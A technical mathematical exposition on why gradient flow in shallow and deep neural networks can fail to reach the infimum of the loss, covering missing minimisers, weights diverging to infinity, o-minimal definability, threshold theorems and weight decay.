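In a polynomial network, each neuron raises w·x to a fixed power p instead of applying ReLU, so that f(x) = Σ a_i (w_i · x)^p. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, proved that gradient flow can fail in these networks at any width if p is even. As in linear networks, the flow conserves a quantity for each neuron:

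a_i² − |w_i|²/p.

In a two-layer ReLU network, gradient flow keeps a_i² − ‖w_i‖² constant for each neuron i, where a_i is the neuron's output weight and w_i its input weights. If this quantity is positive at the start, a_i can never reach zero, so it never changes sign. If this holds for every neuron and every a_i starts positive, the network's output can never become negative. Training then can't fit a target that is negative everywhere, although the network can represent it. The flow either diverges or ends at a minimum that isn't global. These starting points form an open set, so a random start has a positive probability of being one of them.

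With one neuron, p = 2, and one example with input 1 and label −1, the loss is ½(aw² + 1)², and gradient flow conserves a² − w²/2. From a = 1, w = 1, this quantity is ½, and the flow converges to a ≈ 0.71, w = 0, where the loss is ½. From a = 0.5, w = 1, the quantity is −¼, so the output weight a passes through zero and the flow converges to a ≈ −0.69, w ≈ 1.20, where the loss is zero.

A path leads from the bad end point to lower loss without the loss ever rising. Once w is zero, a can move from 0.71 to a negative value without changing the loss, and the loss then falls as w grows. Gradient flow does not take this path because the gradient at the end point is zero. Arjevani and colleagues note that in sufficiently wide networks, a path along which the loss never rises leads from any point towards the infimum, but bad local minima still exist.

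These failures become rarer as the width grows, because they require every neuron to start with the wrong sign fixed. With one input and standard normal weights, a single neuron does so with probability 0.30, and ten neurons all do so with probability 7 × 10⁻⁶.

### Why very wide networks still converge

In the ReLU theorems, one or a few bad neurons are enough to miss the infimum, so width makes failure more likely. In the polynomial networks, failure requires every neuron to be bad, so width makes it less likely. The effects differ because a network that cannot fit the target exactly needs every neuron to reach its lowest loss, while one with many spare neurons can still fit the data when some are inactive.

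The proofs for very wide networks fix the training set and make the network wide enough to fit it. The theorem of Do and colleagues does not apply there, because it assumes that the infimum of the loss is positive. Their training inputs are distinct, so the infimum can be positive only if the network is too small to fit the data. Zhang and colleagues showed that one hidden layer and 2N + d weights are enough to fit N examples with d inputs each. The theorem can therefore apply to ever larger networks only if the training set grows with them.

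| Result | Network | Data | Infimum | What width does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep ReLU, width polynomial in N | N separated examples | zero | makes it likely that the loss falls below any target |
| Jentzen and Riekert | one hidden layer, ReLU | inputs fill a cube, target not representable | positive | makes it unlikely that the loss approaches the infimum |
| Do and colleagues | deep ReLU | finite, distinct inputs, too many to fit | positive | makes it unlikely that the loss approaches the infimum |
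| Arjevani and colleagues | one hidden layer, even power, can represent the target | full distribution or enough examples | zero | makes the known bad starts rarer |

The theorems also set different standards for success. Under the ReLU non-convergence theorems, a run fails if its loss stays even 10⁻⁹ above the infimum for its width. The mean-field corollary in the previous section guarantees only a loss within ε of the infimum for a wide enough network, so both kinds of result could hold. The corollary also covers smooth activation functions such as GELU, whose slope is not exactly zero on a whole half-line, so the argument about inactive neurons does not apply directly. Very negative inputs still give these neurons extremely small gradients, so in finite precision they may behave much like inactive ones.

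### What restarts can repair

Restarting from new random weights helps when each attempt has a fixed chance of success. In the two-patch network, that chance is at least ¼, so the probability that 20 attempts all fail is at most about 0.3%. Because the infimum of this network's loss is zero, one can tell from the final loss which attempts succeeded. If the infimum is positive and unknown, one can keep the run with the lowest loss but cannot tell from that loss whether a better minimum exists.

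At large width, random restarts are useless against the failures that the ReLU theorems describe. For the target x² and 100 neurons, success would take at least 70 billion attempts on average. Changing the distribution of the starting weights is more effective. Large enough positive biases make every neuron active at the start, but training may still miss the global minimum because other spurious minima may remain.

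No restart can lower the infimum itself, so a network too small for its data needs more neurons.

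## Can the loss approach zero when no weights give zero loss?

In the previous section's failures, the loss stayed above its infimum. But even when the infimum is zero, there may be no weights that attain it, as with e^θ in the first section. This happens with ordinary networks even when the target is as simple as x².

### Two softplus neurons and a parabola

Take the seven-weight network from the first section with softplus activation σ, and let the target be x² for x uniform between −1 and 1. Gallon and colleagues describe a family of weights for this task that depends on one number h > 0:

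f_h(x) = (4/h²) · [σ(hx) + σ(−hx)] − 8 ln 2/h².

The input weights are h and −h, both output weights are 4/h², and the hidden biases are zero. Near zero, softplus has the expansion

σ(z) = ln 2 + z/2 + z²/8 − z⁴/192 + …

In the sum σ(hx) + σ(−hx), the linear terms cancel, and the last term of f_h removes the two constants ln 2. Multiplying by 4/h² leaves

f_h(x) = x² − h²x⁴/24 + …

The average of x⁸ over the interval is 1/9, so the mean squared error is about h⁴/5184.

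| h | Output weights | Constant term | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −5.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 400 | −555 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | −55,452 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |

As h shrinks, the network uses an ever smaller piece of the softplus curve, which looks more and more like a parabola, and magnifies it more and more. Output weights ten times as large make the error 100 times smaller. (Gallon and colleagues give a bound of order h³ for the error at each x. The expansion shows that it is of order h², but their conclusion that the loss tends to zero still holds.)

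### Why the fit is never exact

Gallon and colleagues prove in a few lines that no softplus network with one hidden layer equals x² on the interval, however many neurons it has. The slope of the network is

f'(x) = Σ a_k w_k σ'(w_k x + b_k).

Since σ' lies between 0 and 1, the network's slope never exceeds Σ |a_k w_k| in magnitude. The slope of x² is 2x, which is unbounded, so the network and x² differ somewhere on the real line. They must also differ between −1 and 1, because both are analytic, and analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere. With h = 0.1, for example, f_h follows the parabola near the origin but approaches a straight line of slope 40 for large x.

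The infimum of the loss is therefore zero, and no weights attain it. *The Coercivity Gap in Neural PDE Solvers* (Zuazua, 2026) proves that the norm of the weights must tend to infinity whenever the loss approaches its infimum. Suppose that the loss tends to the infimum along some sequence of weights, and that infinitely many of these weights stay within a bounded region. A subsequence of them converges to a finite point θ*. Because the loss is continuous, its value at θ* is the infimum, which contradicts the fact that no weights attain it. The proof does not use gradients, so it applies to any training method, including gradient descent and Adam.

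The converse is false. In the one-weight example from the first section, the weight escapes from the start 2 although a zero-loss solution exists at 0. A ReLU network can likewise approach the zero function with exploding weights, as in

(1/ε) · [σ(x + ε²) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − ε²)].

This is a spike of height ε and slope 1/ε. As ε shrinks, the function tends to zero everywhere, but the growing slope forces the weights to grow. Setting all weights to zero gives this limit exactly. A network can thus compute almost the same function as a zero-loss solution while its weights are far from any weights that compute that solution.

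### Sets of functions with missing limits

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, asked whether the functions that a network of fixed size can compute form a closed set, meaning one that contains the limits of all its convergent sequences. If they do not, some target function is a limit of functions the network can compute, but the network cannot compute the target itself. The loss for that target can then get arbitrarily close to zero, but no weights make it zero.

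They proved that the set is not closed for any commonly used activation function when distance is measured by mean squared error. When distance is measured by the largest error at any input, the set is not closed for the smooth activation functions they list, including softplus, tanh and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They did not settle whether it is closed under this second measure for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

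One way to leave the set is to let two neurons nearly coincide. The difference

n · [σ(x + 1/n) − σ(x)]

tends to the derivative σ'(x) as n grows, while the output weights n and −n go to infinity. For ReLU, the derivative is a step from 0 to 1, which no ReLU network can compute because its output is continuous.

A finite network with a bounded activation function cannot exactly represent even a sloping line such as y = x, because its output is bounded. A single logistic neuron can come close, since 4n/(1 + e^(−x/n)) − 2n differs from x by only about x³/(12n²). Softplus neurons can represent x exactly, since σ(x) − σ(−x) = x.

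### Polynomials in deep networks

Kranz and colleagues extended the x² example to deep networks and to every polynomial of degree two or more. Their theorem covers activation functions with three properties:

- **Sublinear.** The function grows at most in proportion to its input.
- **Analytic.** It equals its own power series near every point.
- **Definable.** It belongs to a class of functions that mathematicians build from well-behaved operations and that cannot oscillate forever. The class excludes the sine function on the whole line.

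Softplus, tanh, the logistic function, GELU, swish and Mish have all three properties.

The argument bounds the network's growth layer by layer. Along any straight line through the origin of the input space, a definable function of this kind grows at most linearly exactly when its slope is bounded. The first layer computes linear functions, whose slopes are constant. Applying the activation function multiplies one bounded slope by another, and the next layer adds finitely many of the resulting functions. A network of any depth therefore has bounded slope along every such line. A polynomial of degree two or more has unbounded slope along some such line, so the network cannot equal it everywhere. Both functions are analytic, so they cannot agree on any small region either.

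A second theorem shows that a large enough network of fixed size approximates the polynomial arbitrarily well. This is stronger than the universal approximation theorem, in which the network grows as the error shrinks. The construction generalises the parabola. For one input and degree n, choose a point z₀ where the n-th derivative of σ is not zero. The output of a neuron with a small input weight h is then

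σ(z₀ + hx) = (a polynomial of degree n − 1) + c hⁿxⁿ + …

Dividing by c hⁿ gives xⁿ plus lower powers of x, whose coefficients may be huge. The lower powers form a polynomial of degree n − 1, which the remaining neurons cancel by the same method. This neuron's output weight grows like 1/hⁿ, so a cubic needs weights of order 1/h³.

For a polynomial of degree n with m inputs and r outputs, the theorem requires one hidden layer with at least

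r · (C(n + m, m) − m)

neurons, where C(n + m, m) is the number of ways to choose m objects from n + m. For x² this gives C(3, 1) − 1 = 2, as in the example. With ten inputs, it gives 56 neurons for degree two and 276 for degree three. The earlier hidden layers must be at least as wide as the input and the later ones at least as wide as the output. These layers only pass values on, since (σ(z₀ + hx) − σ(z₀))/(σ'(z₀)h) is close to x for small h.

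Kranz and colleagues note that the formula often gives far more neurons than necessary. For x⁷y⁹ it gives a layer of 151 neurons, but two hidden layers of 16 and 4 neurons are enough, because the first can approximate x⁷ and y⁹ separately and the second can multiply them.

Under these conditions, gradient flow escapes to infinity if its starting loss is low enough.

### The number of data points

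The growth argument compares functions on a whole region, but training uses finitely many points, and a network can fit x² exactly when there are few of them. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, two softplus neurons with input weights 1 and −1, output weights of about 4.163 and a constant of about −5.771 give the labels 1, 0 and 1 exactly. The infimum of the loss is still zero, but here these weights attain it.

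The proof by Kranz and colleagues uses more data points than weights. It counts the dimensions of the datasets that some network fits exactly. Suppose the network has K weights and the N inputs have m coordinates each:

1. All possible lists of N inputs form a space of dimension mN.
2. Choosing a particular set of weights uses K dimensions.
3. For these weights, the network agrees with the polynomial only on a set of dimension at most m − 1. The N inputs must all lie in this set, which leaves at most (m − 1)N dimensions for them.
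4. The lists that some weights fit exactly therefore have dimension at most K + (m − 1)N. This is less than mN whenever N > K.

A set of lower dimension than the space containing it has probability zero under any distribution with a density. If eight inputs are drawn at random from such a distribution, then with probability one the seven-weight network has no zero-loss solution for x².

For one input variable, Kranz and colleagues also prove a version that holds for any N distinct inputs, provided N exceeds the largest number of points at which a network of the given size can agree with the polynomial. Definability guarantees that this number is finite, but the theorem gives no formula for it. Without definability, there may be no largest number. For example, sin(kπx) has a single weight k, but it vanishes at as many points between −1 and 1 as we like if k is large enough.

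Having more data points than weights is sufficient, but the loss can also fail to attain its infimum with fewer. Gallon and colleagues show that a network with one logistic neuron, which has four weights, may lack a minimiser with only three data points. One example has inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, 0 and 1. The network's output rises everywhere, falls everywhere or is constant, so it cannot be equal at −1 and 0 but different at 1. However, the values of 1/(1 + e^(−w(x − ½))) at the three inputs approach the labels as w grows.

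Adding neurons usually removes this kind of obstacle. The convergence theorems for very wide networks apply when weights outnumber data points, a case the theorem of Kranz and colleagues does not cover, so the results do not conflict.

### Labels that no limit can reach

For labels unrelated to any polynomial, having more data than weights has a stronger effect. With Q outputs for each of N examples, a perfect fit must satisfy QN conditions. Chen and Muñoz Ewald's result from the first section, that networks with fewer than QN weights generically have no zero-loss solution, relies on the neural tangent kernel.

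This matrix has QN rows, but its rank is at most the number of weights K, so gradient flow can change the outputs in at most K independent directions at any moment. At a critical point, the errors vanish in those directions, but some error generically remains in the other directions, which number at least QN − K.

Chen and Muñoz Ewald also conclude that gradient flow cannot approach zero loss in this case, but their proof examines only critical points, which lie at finite weights. A further dimension count covers weights that diverge to infinity. For fixed inputs, the network's possible outputs form a set of dimension at most K in a space of dimension QN. If the activation function is definable, adding all the limits of this set does not raise its dimension. Almost every choice of labels therefore lies at a positive distance from the set, so the infimum of the loss is positive.

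The labels x_j² in the softplus example are an exception because they lie exactly on a missing limit. For the seven-weight softplus network, there are thus three different situations:

| Training data | Infimum of the loss | Do any weights attain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs −1, 0, 1 with labels x² | zero | yes |
| Eight or more random inputs with labels x² | zero | no |
| Eight or more inputs with generic labels | positive | depends on the data |

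Even large networks can be under-parameterised by this count. ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, imposes 1.2 billion conditions, far more than the number of weights in a network with 25 million. Such a network could reach zero squared loss only if the data had special structure, such as the tight clusters in Chen and Muñoz Ewald's earlier construction. The CIFAR-10 training set imposes only 500,000 conditions (50,000 images times ten outputs), fewer than the 1.2 million or more weights of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

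### When ReLU networks have a minimiser

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, however, Dereich and Kassing proved in 2024 that some choice of weights attains the infimum of the squared loss when the target is continuous. Gallon and colleagues state this result for networks with one input and Lipschitz targets, meaning targets of bounded steepness.

The loss can approach a value that no finite weights reach only if two neurons nearly coincide and form a jump. A jump cannot be the best fit to a continuous target. If its position is optimal, the target's value there lies midway between the two ends of the jump, since otherwise moving the jump slightly would reduce the error. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp between the same two ends then cuts the squared error within that narrow interval to about a third, so a network with finite weights has a lower loss than the limit.

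For a target that itself has a jump, this argument fails. Let the target on the interval from 0 to 1 be 0 up to ½ and 1 afterwards. Two ReLU neurons can form a ramp of width δ around ½, with a mean squared error of δ/12. This tends to zero with δ, but no continuous function equals the step. Gallon and colleagues prove that for any weights θ of norm at least 1, the error is at least

1/(32‖θ‖²).

An error of 10⁻⁶ thus requires a norm of at least 177. The ramp reaches this error with a norm of about 610 when its input and output weights have equal magnitude.

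With finitely many training points the problem disappears, because the ramp fits between the last input before the step and the first one after it. But this gap shrinks as the dataset grows, so an exact fit needs larger weights. Petersen and colleagues prove more generally that if the target has no best approximation among the functions the network can compute, the weights of networks that nearly minimise the training loss go to infinity, in probability, as the number of examples grows.

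Having a minimiser does not make the ReLU network more accurate. Two ReLU neurons attain a minimum mean squared error of 0.0011 on x². No weights attain the softplus network's infimum, but at h = 1 its weights are moderate and its error is 0.00017.

### Two hidden layers

Petersen and colleagues conjectured that ReLU networks of any depth form a closed set when error is measured by its largest value. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (Martinet and Bungert, 2026) disproves this for networks with two or more inputs and two hidden layers, using a counterexample with layers of 4 and 6 neurons.

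The limit in their construction is a continuous, piecewise linear function that a larger ReLU network can compute but the given one cannot. They take this function as the target and use a loss that penalises errors in both the output and its slope. They show that this loss has an infimum of zero that no weights attain, and that the weights diverge as the loss approaches zero. The same follows for the ordinary squared loss over the whole input region, because the largest error also tends to zero along their sequence.

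The guarantee for Lipschitz targets does not extend beyond one hidden layer, since a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is Lipschitz. For one hidden layer, Martinet and Bungert strengthen the positive result by proving that minimisers exist for a wide range of losses that involve the function's slope. Such losses rule out jumps in the limit.

### How much the large weights matter

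Petersen and colleagues call exploding weights "highly undesirable in practice" because they make numerical optimisation unstable. Zuazua, who studies networks that solve differential equations, objects that large weights alone do not show that the approximation has failed. When the loss controls the distance to the true solution, a small loss means an accurate function, because the error bound does not depend on the size of the weights.

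Both points apply to the parabola. In exact arithmetic, the network at h = 0.01 has an error of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at any input. But it computes values between −1 and 1 as the difference of two numbers near 55,000. In single precision, the 32-bit format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.004 apart. Rounding therefore causes errors roughly a thousand times larger than the error in exact arithmetic, and the network at h = 0.1 is more accurate in single precision.

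### Bounded weights and weight decay

Petersen and colleagues show that if all weights must stay within a fixed bound, the functions a network can represent form a compact set. Some choice of weights therefore attains the lowest loss possible within that bound.

Adding a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss also guarantees a minimiser, for any λ > 0. Let L(0) be the loss with all weights zero. Any weights with ‖θ‖² > L(0)/λ have a penalised loss above L(0), so they cannot be minimisers. The remaining weights form a closed ball, on which a continuous function attains its minimum. The penalty also guarantees a minimiser for cross-entropy, which otherwise has none for a different reason, which is that larger outputs keep lowering the loss.

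Zuazua stresses that such devices rule out escape by assumption and leave the original loss unchanged. They produce a minimiser of a different function, and when no zero-loss solution exists, the original loss at that minimiser is positive.

For the parabola, the price is easy to calculate. A penalty of λ = 10⁻⁶ on the squared output weights adds 2λ(4/h²)² to the mean squared error. The total is approximately

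h⁴/5184 + 32λ/h⁴.

The penalised loss is lowest at h ≈ 0.8, where the output weights are about 6.3 and the error is about 8 × 10⁻⁵. Without the penalty, h could keep shrinking, and the error would be 4,000 times smaller at h = 0.1. The error at the optimum is proportional to √λ, so a penalty 100 times weaker lowers it only tenfold. For h = 0.1 to be optimal, λ would have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Weights outside this family can give a somewhat lower penalised loss, but none brings the error to zero.

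Kranz and colleagues point out that weight decay in the optimiser AdamW also prevents divergence. Each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate η and shrinks it by the factor 1 − ηλ. A weight therefore cannot grow much beyond 1/λ, which is 100 for the common setting λ = 0.01, and the output weights of 400 at h = 0.1 already exceed this limit.

How the penalised solutions behave as the penalty goes to zero depends on whether the original loss has a minimiser. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Martinet and Bungert prove that, up to subsequences, the penalised solutions approach a minimiser of the original loss that has the smallest possible weights. For softplus networks and x², the original loss has no minimiser, and the penalised solutions do not approach any finite point. Within the family f_h, the best output weights grow like λ^(−1/4), so reducing the penalty 10,000-fold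 makes them ten times larger.

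## What does a low enough initial loss guarantee?

The softplus network in the previous section can approximate x² with an error as close to zero as we like, but no weights make the error exactly zero. This doesn't guarantee that training will bring the loss close to zero, because gradient flow could stop at a saddle or a local minimum, or the weights could go to infinity while the loss levels off above zero. Kranz and colleagues proved that neither happens once the loss is low enough.

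### The dichotomy and the threshold

Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth and width. The activation function and the loss must be definable, with continuous derivatives that never become infinitely steep. The smooth activation functions from the previous section's theorem on polynomials qualify, as do the squared loss and binary cross-entropy. ReLU is definable, but its slope jumps, so the theorem does not cover it. The data may either be a finite training set with any labels or follow a smooth definable density on a bounded region, with a smooth definable target.

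The theorem first establishes a dichotomy. From every start, gradient flow does one of two things:

- The weights converge to a critical point.
- The norm of the weights tends to infinity, and the loss tends to an asymptotic critical value, which is a critical value "at infinity" in a sense defined below.

Endless circling is therefore impossible, and so is a path that keeps making ever longer excursions and coming back.

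The second part is that, for each network and dataset, there is an ε > 0 such that if the loss is ever less than ε above its infimum, it tends to the infimum. Kranz and colleagues call a start below this threshold a sufficiently good initialisation. This result does not establish whether the weights converge or diverge.

### Definable functions

The proof depends on definability, a concept from mathematical logic. One starts with all sets described by polynomial equations and inequalities, and may add the graphs of further functions, such as e^x. One then forms every set that can be built from these using unions, intersections, complements, products and projections onto fewer coordinates. The resulting collection is *o-minimal* if every subset of the real line in it consists of finitely many points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph belongs to some o-minimal collection.

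The exponential function passes this test, as Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s. For example, e^x > 3x holds on exactly two intervals, below about 0.62 and above about 1.51. The sine function fails because it has infinitely many separate zeros, but its restriction to a bounded interval is definable.

GELU needs a larger collection, which Wilkie showed to be o-minimal in 1999. This collection contains the Pfaffian functions, which are built up in a list where each function's derivative is a polynomial in x, the function itself and the functions before it. For softplus, the list starts with the logistic function s, whose derivative is s − s², and softplus comes next because its derivative is s. For GELU, the list starts with the bell curve φ, whose derivative is −xφ. Sine and cosine cannot form such a list, because the derivative of each involves the other.

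Sums, products and compositions of functions from one such collection are also in that collection, so the training loss of a network with definable parts is a definable function of the weights.

A loss with a sine in it shows what could go wrong otherwise:

L(θ) = (2 + sin θ)/√(1 + θ²).

This loss has an infimum of zero, but no θ attains it. It has a local minimum near every point where sin θ = −1, with a loss of about 1/θ. Near θ = 99, for example, gradient flow gets stuck at a loss of about 0.01. For every ε > 0, gradient flow gets stuck from some starting points with loss below ε, so no initial loss is low enough to guarantee convergence to zero loss.

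### Why a flow that keeps returning must converge

Suppose the norm of the weights does not tend to infinity. The flow then returns to some bounded region at arbitrarily late times, so it comes arbitrarily close to some point θ* again and again. Let c be the loss at θ*. Since the loss never rises, it tends to c.

In 1998, Krzysztof Kurdyka extended an inequality of Łojasiewicz to definable functions. Near θ*, there is an increasing function ψ with ψ(0) = 0 such that

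ψ'(L(θ) − c) · |∇L(θ)| ≥ 1 wherever L(θ) is slightly above c.

Along the flow, ψ(L − c) falls at the rate ψ'(L − c)·|∇L|², which is at least |∇L|, the speed of the weights. So as long as the flow stays near θ*, it travels a distance there of at most the value of ψ(L − c) when it arrived.

For any small distance δ, there is a late time when the weights are within δ/2 of θ* and ψ(L − c) is below δ/2. The remaining path is then too short to leave the ball of radius δ around θ*. This holds for every small δ, so the weights converge to θ*.

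The local condition |∇L|² ≥ αL from the proofs for wide networks is a special case of Kurdyka's inequality, with c = 0 and ψ(s) = 2√(s/α). Kurdyka's inequality is weaker and holds near every point of any definable loss. For L = θ⁴, for example, the ratio |∇L|²/L is 16θ², which has no positive lower bound near the minimum, so the local condition fails. Kurdyka's inequality still holds with ψ(s) = s^(1/4), and the flow converges, though only at the rate 1/√(8t). No such ψ exists for the Mexican hat, because its spiral path is infinitely long while the function falls by a finite amount.

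Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues (2023) used the same inequality in *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* to prove that, for ReLU networks, every gradient flow that does not diverge converges.

The limit θ* must be a critical point. Integrating dL/dt = −|∇L|² gives

∫₀ᵗ |∇L|² ds = L(θ(0)) − L(θ(t)) ≤ L(θ(0)),

so the squared gradient has a finite integral over all time. If the gradient tended to something other than zero, this integral would be infinite.

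### Critical values at infinity

If the weights escape, the loss still converges to some value c, and the same integral shows what kind of value it is. A number c is an asymptotic critical value if there are weights θ₁, θ₂, … such that

‖θ_n‖ → ∞, L(θ_n) → c and ‖θ_n‖ · |∇L(θ_n)| → 0.

The definition of an asymptotic critical value requires the product of the parameter norm and the gradient norm to tend to zero, and the loss y²/(1 + x²) shows why. Along the line y = sx, the loss tends to s² and its gradient tends to zero as x grows, so if a vanishing gradient were enough, every positive number would be an asymptotic critical value. But the product tends to 2|s|(1 + s²), which is zero only for s = 0. With the full definition, 0 is the only asymptotic critical value.

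The proof that an escaping flow always ends at such a value uses a bound on how fast the norm can grow. After time t, the norm is at most ‖θ(0)‖ + √(t·L(θ(0))). If ‖θ‖·|∇L| stayed above some positive number from a certain time on, |∇L|² would be at least of order 1/t. Its integral over time would then be infinite, which contradicts the finite bound above. So ‖θ‖·|∇L| must come arbitrarily close to zero along some sequence of times.

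### The gap above the infimum

A definable loss has finitely many critical values, because its critical points form finitely many connected pieces and the loss is constant on each. D'Acunto proved in 2000 that definable functions also have finitely many asymptotic critical values. Kranz and colleagues call the two kinds together the generalised critical values.

There are finitely many generalised critical values, so there is a gap ε between the infimum of the loss and the next one above it. If the loss drops below the infimum plus ε during gradient flow, it must converge to the infimum, because it never rises and can only converge to a generalised critical value.

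For very small models, one can work out all these values by hand.

| Loss | Critical values | Asymptotic critical values | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^θ | none | 0 | no limit |
| Two-weight linear network, ½(ab − 1)² | 0 and ½ | 0 | ½ |
| One-weight example, correct output 0 | 0 and ⅛ | 0 | ⅛ |
| One-weight example, correct output −½ | 0 and ½ | ⅛ | ⅛ |

For the two-weight linear network, the threshold is the loss at the saddle, which is the deficiency margin that Arora and colleagues require. The table also shows that gradient flow need not approach an asymptotic critical value. The linear network has such a value at 0, since ab = 1 at (n, 1/n) for every n, but its conservation law prevents any flow from escaping to infinity.

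In the one-weight example with correct output −½, every starting weight with a loss below ⅛ is negative and leads to the zero-loss solution at −1. A starting weight of 0.5 also leads there, although its loss is 0.405, so a loss below ⅛ is sufficient in this example but not necessary.

### Polynomial targets

If some weights attain the infimum, the threshold does not determine whether the flow converges or escapes to infinity. For polynomial targets of degree two or more, no weights attain it when the network and the dataset are large enough, as the previous section explained. Kranz and colleagues combine this with the threshold to obtain their main result, that in this case every gradient flow whose loss is ever below ε escapes to infinity while its loss tends to zero.

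The threshold makes the loss tend to zero, and since no weights attain that value, their norm must tend to infinity.

No zero-loss solution exists in this setting, so training cannot end at one, whether the initialisation is good or bad. A bad initialisation may, however, lead to a critical point with positive loss.

Kranz and colleagues write, when introducing this result, that gradient flow "almost always diverges to infinity" for such targets. The corollary they prove is weaker, because it covers only flows whose loss falls below ε and does not estimate how many starting points lead there.

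### The earlier result for ReLU

In 2022, Gallon and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks, with the previous section's step from 0 to 1 as the target. Networks with two or more hidden neurons can approach this step but not reproduce it. For each such width, there is an ε > 0 such that every gradient flow with an initial loss below ε escapes to infinity. Because ReLU is not differentiable at zero, they define the flow through smooth approximations of ReLU.

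No general theorem on critical values was available for this case, so the proof bounds the loss at all critical points directly, by induction on the number of hidden neurons. With one neuron on the interval from 0 to 1, every critical point has a loss (mean squared error) of at least 1/36. With more neurons, the network at a critical point may have a superfluous one. A smaller network then computes the same function, so the bound for that network applies. If every neuron is needed, the proof splits into cases by the positions of the kinks and gives a positive lower bound in each.

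A flow that does not escape converges to a critical point. A flow that starts below the bound cannot converge to one, because its loss never rises, so it must escape.

For two hidden neurons, the explicit threshold is 1/864, or about 0.0012. The previous section's ramp has an error of δ/12, so it must be narrower than 1/72 of the interval to get below this threshold. With evenly balanced weights, such a ramp has a weight norm of about 18. The previous section's lower bound on the error, 1/(32‖θ‖²), implies that any weights below the threshold have a norm above 5.2. If all seven weights start as independent standard normal numbers, their norm exceeds 5.2 only about once in 3,000 draws, and most of those draws will not resemble a step. The true threshold may be higher, since 1/864 is only a lower bound on the loss at critical points.

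The 2022 theorem does not show that the loss of these escaping flows tends to zero. In principle, the weights could diverge to infinity while the loss converges to a value between 0 and ε. Kranz and colleagues rule this out for smooth activation functions by also counting the critical values at infinity.

### How fast the weights can escape

Gallon and colleagues also derived the speed limit used above. The weights move at speed |∇L|, so the distance they cover up to time t is at most the integral of |∇L|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √t times the square root of the integral of |∇L|², which gives

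‖θ(t)‖ ≤ ‖θ(0)‖ + √(t · (L(θ(0)) − L(θ(t)))) ≤ ‖θ(0)‖ + √(t · L(θ(0))).

A flow that starts at the origin with a loss of 1 has a norm of at most 10 at time 100 and at most 100 at time 10,000. Reaching a norm of 1,000 takes at least a million units of time, or 100 million steps of gradient descent at a step size of 0.01, if gradient descent follows the flow. In the one-weight example, the weight that starts at 2 is near 14 at time 10,000, and the upper bound at that time is 30.

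The bound also holds from any later time T, with L(θ(T)) replacing the initial loss and distance measured from θ(T). Since L(θ(t)) converges, the amount by which the loss can still fall after T becomes arbitrarily small as T grows. Every escape is therefore eventually slower than any fixed positive multiple of √t.

For the step target, the speed limit also bounds how fast the loss can fall. To reach an error of 10⁻⁶, and thus a norm of at least 177, a flow that starts from the ramp with norm 18 and a loss of 1/864 needs at least

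(177 − 18)² × 864 ≈ 22 million

units of time. The loss does tend to zero for some escaping flows of this kind, but a computer would see only the beginning of the process.

### The direction of the weights

The direction θ/‖θ‖ can converge even when the norm grows without bound. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it does for a class of classification networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. This property excludes biases and skip connections. They assume an initial loss below 1/n for n examples, which, unlike ε, is an explicit threshold. With the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is positive for a correct classification, the examples' losses then sum to less than 1, so each is below 1 and the network already classifies every example correctly.

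Kranz and colleagues had to leave open whether the direction converges for general smooth networks. Earlier proofs of convergence covered functions from o-minimal collections in which nothing grows faster than a polynomial. These proofs do not apply to softplus, tanh and the logistic function, which involve the exponential.

In November 2026, Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck settled the question in *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* by proving that the direction converges along every gradient flow of a definable function with a continuous gradient. They also proved that the direction turns by a finite total angle over all time. These results cover fully connected networks with definable, continuously differentiable activation functions and losses, from any initial weights and with no requirement that the loss be low.

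The theorem also applies when the weights converge to a point, and it shows that the direction from which they approach that point has a limit. René Thom conjectured this for analytic functions, and Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved it. The new theorem extends their result to all definable functions.

The falling loss alone does not guarantee that the direction of the weights settles. Suppose their norm grows like t^(1/4) and their direction turns at the rate 1/t. Their sideways speed is then t^(−3/4), whose square has a finite integral, so this motion is consistent with a finite drop in the loss. But the integral of 1/t is infinite, so the direction would never settle. It would complete a full turn each time t grows by a factor of about 535.

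The proof of Do and colleagues rules this out in several steps:

1. They describe the weights by their direction and by the number r = 1/‖θ‖, which tends to zero in an escape.
2. They look for a quantity Q that falls by at least as much as the direction turns. Near a finite point, Kurdyka's function ψ of the loss does a similar job. At infinity, Q must depend on r as well as on the loss.
3. Because the loss is definable, they can divide the plane of all pairs (r, loss) into finitely many regions near r = 0, with one suitable transformation of the loss for each. Q is a weighted combination of these transformations.
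4. Between any two late times, the change in Q is at most minus the angle turned, plus an error that depends only on how r moves.
5. Q stays between zero and a fixed number, and they show that the total error is finite. The total angle is therefore finite as well.

The theorem fails for some analytic functions that are not definable, so smoothness alone is not enough.

The limiting direction of the weights does not always determine which function the network approaches. In the previous section's family f_h, for example, as h shrinks, the input weights' share of the norm tends to zero, and the direction tends to one with input weights of zero, output weights of 0.505 each and a constant of −0.70. A network whose weights point exactly in that direction outputs zero for every input, because the parabola comes entirely from the input weights.

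### How low is low enough?

The threshold theorem proves that ε exists but does not give its value, because D'Acunto's theorem shows that there are finitely many critical values without locating them. One can still find upper limits on ε. With the squared loss, any network has a critical point where every parameter is zero except the final bias, and the output is the best constant prediction. A gradient flow that starts there never moves, so if this prediction is not optimal, ε can be at most its loss minus the infimum. For x² on the interval from −1 to 1, this limit is a mean squared error of 0.089.

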